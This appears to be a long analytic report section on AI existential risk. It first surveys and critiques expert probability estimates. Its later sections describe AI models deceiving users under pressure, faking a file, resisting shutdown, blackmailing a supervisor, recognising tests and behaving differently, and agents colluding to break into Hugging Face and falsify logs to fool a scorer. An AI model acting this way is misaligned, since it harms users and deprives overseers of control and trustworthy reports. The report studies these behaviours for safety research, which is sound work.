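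The last premise, that losing control would be an existential catastrophe, is mostly a matter of values. The superforecasters gave it a 40 per cent probability and Carlsmith gave it 95, and he was reluctant to defer to them because he considers the question largely philosophical. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* points out that machines which destroyed humanity would presumably build their own civilisation, whereas an asteroid would leave a barren planet. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI might eventually be right, and that some AI systems might deserve moral concern. But he wants humanity to choose that future deliberately, and he sees little reason to expect that intelligent machines would come to value what is good. The dispute matters most to people who care chiefly about the distant future, because anyone who cares mainly about people alive today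 has reason enough to fear that AI would kill or subjugate them, even if the machines flourished afterwards.

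## What experts estimate and why they differ

Theory doesn't settle several of Carlsmith's premises, so people often look to AI researchers for estimates of the risk. Surveys have collected many estimates, but these depend on who replies and how they interpret the question. Some well-informed people give estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Its latest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, such as the NeurIPS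 conference. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

In answer to one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers. The blogger Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more.

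*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The 1,321 who received the same question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. They disagreed just as widely, with the middle 90 per cent of their answers running from 0 to 70 per cent, according to Kauk's calculation in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

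The median doubled in a little over a year, but opinion probably changed much less. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few change their minds. In the latest round, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, counting three versions of the question together. If 49 per cent had done so, the median would have been below 10 per cent. In 2023 the share was between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent, depending on the wording, according to the news site DailyAI. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

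The 2024 answers are also old for this field. A newer poll, run by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026, gives little sign of a dramatic shift. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten of the 103 researchers polled put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more. The poll was small and its wording differed, so it could easily have missed a moderate change.

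### Who answers

Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not take part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Even if researchers who put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would still make up about 34 per cent of the people invited, compared with 51 per cent of those who replied.

Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most of the groups they compared replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about the characteristics they could observe, but it can't rule out that people's opinions affected whether they replied. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent sceptic and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought their framing promoted the existential-risk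 view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. Some of the most worried people work at those companies, as Hubinger's statement showed.

People recruited through their interest in AI risk give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average of 50.5 per cent before the discussion began. Self-selection was probably not the only cause of the high average, because the organisers had adapted the AI Impacts question, adding that development would be "unimpeded" and offering ranges instead of a blank space.

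Surveying only people who know the subject well doesn't remove this problem. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to study it for years, and studying it for years probably makes it seem more serious. A survey of AI researchers in general avoids some of that selection, but it includes many people who have hardly thought about the question.

### What counts as doom

The AI Impacts question covers both extinction and a permanent loss of human power, and it has no deadline. People who repeat the result often mention only extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" in an interview reported in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which everyone survives but machines make all the important decisions. The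 survey cannot show how respondents divided the 10 per cent between the two outcomes.

Other studies cover quite different outcomes. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its standing panel of experts about deaths on a very large scale and about much smaller accidents. It reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study, in which people rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Nearly all the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the study's definition of catastrophe.

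| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| The same experts | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
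| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |

The four results cover different events, although a newspaper could describe them all as the chance of an AI disaster. An event that killed 50 people would be about as deadly as a bad coach crash, and financial losses alone could meet the Delphi definition. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. A peaceful and permanent takeover would count for AI Impacts but not for the Forecasting Research Institute, so neither result sets a limit on the other.

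The panel's answers also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier round, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance and slow progress 28 per cent, which leaves 49 per cent for something in between. Under rapid progress, AI would outdo any human software engineer and shorten years of research to days or weeks. If the risk in the middle case is somewhere from 2 to 10 per cent, the weighted total is about 4 to 8 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because it combines medians and averages from two rounds, and a commenter on the announcement argues that the summary misreports the question about progress.

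Small differences in wording can change experts' forecasts even when the outcome sounds almost the same. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation could be automated. Their combined forecast reached 50 per cent in 2042 for tasks and in 2098 for occupations. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so consistent answers should not be 56 years apart. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. If answers about jobs are this unstable, the second digit of an extinction estimate is not informative.

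### Why only 3 per cent call it their main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Karanam, a member of the team, says they asked an open question in more than 90 countries: "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk. AI Impacts, in the *FAQ* about its own method, puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4 per cent, so the survey shares the others' weakness of a low response rate.

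The UCL and AI Impacts findings can both be accurate, because the UCL team asked people to choose their greatest worry, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. If every researcher thought there was a 5 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity and a 95 per cent chance that it fills the internet with lies, they could all name the lies as their greatest worry, and the median probability of extinction would still be 5 per cent.

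The AI Impacts respondents show much the same pattern. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Researchers can therefore take extinction seriously without ranking it as their greatest concern.

Most respondents evidently don't rank dangers by multiplying probability by the number of deaths. Someone who does might still find the 3 per cent figure puzzling, since a 5 per cent chance of losing eight billion people works out at 400 million deaths on average. Respondents may care more about harm they can already see, or they may not trust their own 5 per cent enough to use it in such a calculation.

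### Public estimates

Individual estimates of p(doom) range from almost nothing to near certainty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99 per cent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Elon Musk has said around 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent. Carlsmith's estimates are towards the low end of this range.

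Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, but he told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, reports that in September 2026 he called a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. These statements are consistent, because a person can have no method for calculating a risk and still think that 0.01 per cent would be far too confident. His figure therefore mostly reflects how worried he is and is much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is.

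A poll of 50 Nordic researchers by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found a similar spread, even though it gave everyone the same definition and a deadline of 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, while others thought it low and the evidence very weak. Another group said too little was known to give any estimate, and surveys that report only a median leave such people out.

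Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Of their explanations, 18 per cent cited surveys, researchers or other experts. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have published. If so, their answers add nothing to the surveys, and their narrow range makes human opinion look much more united than it is.

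### Familiarity with the arguments

Some of the disagreement may arise because many AI researchers have never studied the case for existential risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of NeurIPS papers, and received 111 replies. He found that 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. For the alignment problem the figure was 33 per cent. (His abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't fit his own table.)

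The answers tended to form two clusters. Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own tended to think that people could always turn it off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation wanted more caution. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and Field concludes that the discipline should explain those concepts better.

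His data don't show that explaining these ideas would change many minds. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. Safety researchers, who would be expected to know the terms, made up only about 9 per cent of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. Lack of familiarity also cannot explain LeCun's views, since he has argued about these ideas in public for years.

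Still, Field's results show that people's attitudes to catastrophic risk may do little to determine their views on safety work. In his sample, 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. These respondents might think the usual estimates are too high but that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves attention.

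### What happens when opponents talk

In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring informed people closer to agreement. It recruited 22 people, some of them AI specialists worried about extinction and the rest sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They examined one another's arguments and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100.

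By the end, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent in the concerned group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Neither group had moved far towards the other. One of the more promising questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the participants' forecasts implied that answering even one of the best questions would close only about one point of the 20-point gap.

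Part of the reason is mathematical. If both groups see evidence they consider ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, each should multiply its odds by ten. The concerned group would go from 20 to about 71 per cent, and the sceptics from 0.12 to about 1.2 per cent. Both would be responding correctly, yet the gap between them would grow from about 20 points to 70. People who start this far apart need very strong evidence, or several separate pieces of it, before they agree.

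The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, which included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could be harmful, but they expected the danger to arrive slowly, which would give people more time to respond.

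Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Why They Disagree* without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to break the arguments of guests interviewed on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises: present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs, looking for claims that could not both be true.

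On existential risk, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs, compared with 37 per cent for jobs and 26 per cent for human relationships. The two sides mostly disagreed about what AI will do and what that will cause, and seldom about what it can do now. Values and definitions mattered much more in the debate about AI companions, because people disagreed about whether friendship with a machine was worth having even if it reduced loneliness.

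LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they disagree about whether people can keep future AI under control. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly, so that nobody gains a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence for ever would be like writing the most complicated program ever without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century.

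Yampolskiy and LeCun are partly answering different questions. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, that doesn't make catastrophe likely, since people live with many systems that nobody can guarantee. LeCun argues that defences usually catch up with attacks, but he still has to explain why people could survive the first serious failure. Evidence about how quickly AI improves, and whether people can recover from its failures, would therefore help them more than another exchange of probabilities.

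Koçak and colleagues may have underestimated the role of values. Speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value judgements unstated, and the language models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. Two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers, but a plausible inference can still differ from what the speaker believed. Podcast guests are also an odd sample of experts, since most are well known and used to defending a position. The main finding is more credible because it matches that of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, which used different people and a very different method.

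### How much weight the estimates deserve

In an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent, and Kauk notes that superforecasters differed from experts by roughly a factor of ten. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction, so there is no way to tell which experts' estimates to trust. Knowing how to train a language model helps in judging what the next one will do, but helps less in predicting how governments will react or whether a damaged society can recover. Superforecasters have records on ordinary questions that resolve within a few years, but they may not be as accurate about a technology without precedent.

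Averaging the answers doesn't solve this. An average improves on individual guesses when people make independent mistakes that cancel out, but AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same numbers. If most of them have overlooked the same thing, surveying a thousand more won't reveal it.

The surveys show that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few company insiders seeking attention. Hundreds of researchers with no obvious reason to promote the idea gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance. But experts do not agree that doom is likely, since a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, considers the "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" more telling than the exact percentage, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5%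 or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. She is probably right, because answers this far apart show that the field cannot yet measure the risk. Even so, few people would ignore a 1 per cent chance of extinction if they accepted that figure.

Despite their concern, the researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current speed. They agreed much more about safety research, which 72 per cent wanted to see increased. Only about half put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them want more safety research while putting the risk below 10 per cent.

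## Tests of current models and incidents with AI agents

The experts' estimates depend on how advanced AI systems would behave, and nobody can test those systems yet. But researchers can check whether today's models do some of the things the case for existential risk requires, such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown, or behaving well only when they recognise a test. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents also broke into a real company's systems, which is harder to dismiss than a laboratory scenario.

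The same behaviour can be strong evidence that present systems need safety work but weak evidence of existential risk. An agent that gives its user a false report does harm today, whatever the cause. The false report supports the existential-risk claim only if its cause would persist in much more capable systems and be harder to correct there.

### Deception under pressure

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 1,532 professional tasks, each in two versions. The neutral version contained only routine requirements. The induced version added a reason to deceive, which could be a threat, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. In one task, an editor warned that a missed deadline would mean failure and possible replacement. The facts, files and tools were otherwise the same, and the model always had the information it needed for an honest report.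 Another model, Claude Fable 5, classified each run as deceptive or not, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

The table gives the average share of deceptive runs across the nine models.

| Type of task | Neutral version | Induced version |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Programming | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long tasks in which the facts change | 31.3% | 87.0% |

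Good behaviour in the neutral version did not reliably predict good behaviour in the induced version. On the long tasks, Grok 4.5's deception rate rose from 3 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest induced rate on those tasks, but its rate rose from 1.5 to 48 per cent. In the tool-use tasks, rewards produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and threats produced the least in seven. If fear of replacement were the main cause, threats should have had more effect.

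Xu and colleagues also combined all four inducements in a test of one model, Claude Opus 5. It deceived in 58.7 per cent of runs with one inducement, but with all four it deceived in 19.3 per cent and refused the task in 57 per cent. They think the combination made the manipulation obvious to the model. A heavy-handed scenario can therefore understate how often a model would deceive someone in ordinary work.

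A second study, *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), found much less deception. It had nine models carry out everyday errands in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, with 477 tasks that put some pressure on the agent. In one, a user asked an agent to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file with the original file's name and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task, so a company that trained or chose agents by that score would reward deception.

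Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user in 24.8 per cent of the runs that the study's automated judge could reach a verdict on, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 1.7 per cent. Claude Opus 5 misled the user in none of its 472 runs. In *DecepEval*, however, Claude Opus 5 had deceived in 9 to 58 per cent of neutral runs, depending on the type of task, and in 36 to 83 per cent of induced runs.

The two results came from different tasks, judges and definitions of deception. Zhang and colleagues counted only reports that materially misled the user and that the agent didn't later correct. Both results could be accurate, but neither gives a deception rate for Claude Opus 5 in general. Even zero cases in 472 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 per cent on similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues' main results also cover only the tasks with pressure, so they can't show how much of the deception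 the pressure caused.

### Resistance to shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known shutdown experiment, which Thorstad (2026) examines in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The team gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

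Thorstad isn't surprised that the models resisted shutdown, because the experimenters had told them to finish a task and given them no reason to think shutdown mattered more. When a prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt explained that the models should comply even if shutdown interrupted their work. It fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

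A team at Google DeepMind then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. Telling the models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. So did explaining that the shutdown was meant to erase them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that. Confusion about which instruction took priority explains these results better than instrumental convergence does.

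Thorstad adds that the experiment used only one task, that the task involved no serious harm, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks the experiment does not support the claim that they would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe.

His argument is much less reassuring to someone who uses agents now. People who need to stop an agent quickly may not have time to explain which instruction takes priority, and they can't be expected to know the exact wording that works. An agent that keeps going out of confusion can still delete the wrong files.

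Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in fictional companies. In one version, emails revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) objects that the scenario made a harmful act the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the model may simply have been solving the problem it was given. Some models also reasoned about what was good for the company rather than for themselves. Lynch and colleagues reply that an artificial setting could also make their figures too low. Since the error could run in either direction, the experiment can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour would be in a real office.

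Small changes in wording also affect models' choices. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that every model tested chose the risky option more often when a scenario included an added sentence stressing the task, the model's own value or its long-term interests.

### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough criticism of this kind of research. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and compares studies of AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that they had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

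Summerfield and colleagues think some AI researchers have also relied on striking anecdotes, left out control conditions and written scenarios that invite the behaviour they hope to find. One famous story is that GPT-4 hired an online worker and pretended to be blind to persuade him to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it rarely mention that a researcher suggested using the website and operated it for the model.

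Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models as though they had human motives. If a prompt tells a model both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down, its output may waver between the two, and researchers can report that it tried to avoid shutdown. Its output might waver in the same way if a prompt told it to recommend one dessert but also said another was better, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster on stage tells us little about what he does at home.

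These critics don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They want better experiments because they take the risk seriously, and some later studies have addressed part of their criticism. *DecepEval* has a neutral version of every task. *DecepEval* and *AgentDecept* both leave an honest option open and identify deception by comparing what an agent reported with what it had seen and done. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they are not judging intent.

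*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects public reports of agents deceiving their users. After failing to start another company's model as its user had asked, one agent pretended to be that model for seven hours. A coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault and faked data to support the claim. These reports show that deception happens outside contrived scenarios, but nobody knows how many sessions passed without deception for each one reported, so the same complaint about anecdotes applies.

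The dispute about motives matters a great deal for the existential-risk claim, because a system that only plays roles may have no lasting aim to pursue against people. It matters much less for the present-harm argument, because a user who relied on the fake return label had no real label, whatever the system's motives.

### Recognising a test

Most of this evidence comes from tests, which are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave 12 models transcripts and asked how likely each was to come from a test rather than real use. A model's score was the probability that it ranked a random test transcript above a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and frontier models also did much better than chance.

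Summerfield and colleagues had already warned against reading too much into this kind of result. A model that can tell tests from real use in other conversations may not do so in the conversation it is in. However, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

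A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. If a model deceived in 10 per cent of the cases it took to be real and 1 per cent of those it took to be tests, and it recognised 80 per cent of tests, testing would show a deception rate of 2.8 per cent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10). The rate in real use would be close to 10 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how large this effect is, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises the conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download) behaved little differently when they wrote that they were being tested. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. The companies'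 training against scheming had reduced covert actions but also made the models more likely to recognise tests, so part of the apparent improvement may not carry over to real use.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that altered the internal activity linked to test recognition in three open-weight models. This changed their behaviour on safety tests, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the effect varied in size and direction from model to model. Test results can therefore overstate or understate a model's safety, and the same correction won't work for every model.

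*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The case doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute about existential risk. The patient, deceptive systems in Carlsmith's argument would need to be able to recognise tests, but a model with this ability doesn't necessarily have a hidden aim to protect. It may simply have learned that obvious test questions call for cautious answers.

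### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose agent was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police, and that OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

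OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also let in two independent researchers from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove non-public information from the report.

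OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit flaws in software. The company launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

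The agents got deep into Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied private database records and private software repositories, which they shared with one another. Most of them stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also entered other organisations' systems. The harm was on the scale of an ordinary serious data breach.

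Wijk and colleagues concluded that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method, a defect that affects an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in ExploitGym. These agents had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected the scoring system to notice. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked, so that they could fool it. An early account in Fortune (2026) differed slightly, saying that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test.

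Hundreds of agents broke into a company's systems to get around a check they wrongly thought OpenAI was using. The scorer did not examine how agents had reached their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

In their written reasoning, the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent falsified some entries, though all the cases the investigators found were small experiments. Where the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

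The number of agents and messages is better established than the reasons for the attack, which are inferred from what the agents wrote. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches a decision. Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers acknowledge that it made errors and could have misled them.

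### Loss of control or negligence

On one reading, the incident was an early sign of humans losing control of AI. Nobody told the agents to work together, and many continued to do so for days. They acquired passwords, access and shared tools that none of them had been given, much as instrumental convergence would predict for agents with a goal as narrow as passing a test. Once the attack began, more than 90 per cent of the agents active in the group joined it.

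Other details fit badly with the theory that the agents put their own survival first. Some agents volunteered to run experiments that risked their own tasks for the benefit of the group, and some crashed or ended their own runs as a result. One researcher pointed out to the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse.

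The other reading is that the people running the test were negligent. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, given many agents impossible tasks and left them running for days. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May, and an outage in early July after agents compromised an internal system. OpenAI paused some evaluations, made changes and restarted on 7 July, and the first messages that led to the attack appeared the next day. According to Axios, the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but that does not rule out negligence.

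The two readings are compatible. Negligence explains how the agents got the opportunity, and it makes the incident weaker evidence about carefully supervised agents. It doesn't explain why hundreds of agents continued an attack they had described as unethical. Ordinary software left running in the same badly secured system would probably have caused an outage at worst. Carlsmith's argument also allows for negligence of this kind.

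How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. The person in the earlier example gave even odds to the theory that capable agents commonly seek power, and put the chance of a clear incident at 90 per cent if the theory was true and 30 per cent if it was false. If they count the July intrusion as a clear incident, their confidence in the theory should rise from 50 to 75 per cent. If they think agents with impossible tasks and poor supervision would have cheated like this whether or not the theory is true, it should stay at 50 per cent.

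In Carlsmith's terms, the incident is some evidence that alignment is difficult and that serious failures will happen. It provides little evidence about permanent disempowerment, because the damage was far less than a trillion dollars and the agents lost their access within days.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is an assessment by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Its second edition, published in February 2026, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

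The July incident doesn't overturn that judgement. People shut the agents out, and nothing in the investigation suggests the agents could have survived a determined effort to stop them.

The incident does give more reason for concern than there was in February. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have done alone, so tests of one agent at a time may underestimate what a thousand copies can do together. Hugging Face also contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, which suggests that the owner of a misbehaving system may not be the first to notice. And if models behave differently when they recognise a test, a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

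### Safety work under either reading

People who see the intrusion as an early loss of control and people who blame negligence both have good reason to support research into why it happened. The findings would be useful even to someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero, because Hugging Face suffered a real break-in and companies will go on testing and using agents whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's remedies would work.

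OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack without new research by fixing the impossible tasks, isolating the agents properly and acting on the warnings in May. But people want agents to use email, payments and company software, and isolation can't prevent an agent from lying about a task it has permission to do. *DecepEval* and *AgentDecept* found deception in that kind of ordinary work. The investigation also showed a gap in the available methods, since three experts spent about $400,000 on computing in six days and still could not fully trust the analysis.

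Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect false reports by AI agents. They fed records of the agents' work through an open-weight model and used the model's internal activity as the classifier's input. When they set the classifier to raise a false alarm on 2 per cent of harmless turns, it caught 57 per cent of the runs that contained a false report. At 1 per cent, it caught only 19 per cent. Runs averaged 16 turns, so at the 2 per cent setting about 28 per cent of honest runs would trigger at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. A company could use such a tool to choose which runs a person should check, but it isn't accurate enough to block agents automatically.

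## The safety record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have a much clearer safety record than AI agents. Companies in the United States must report crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and governments have counted human drivers' crashes for decades. Researchers can therefore compare self-driving cars with human drivers, but nobody can yet make a similar comparison for an AI agent that answers email.

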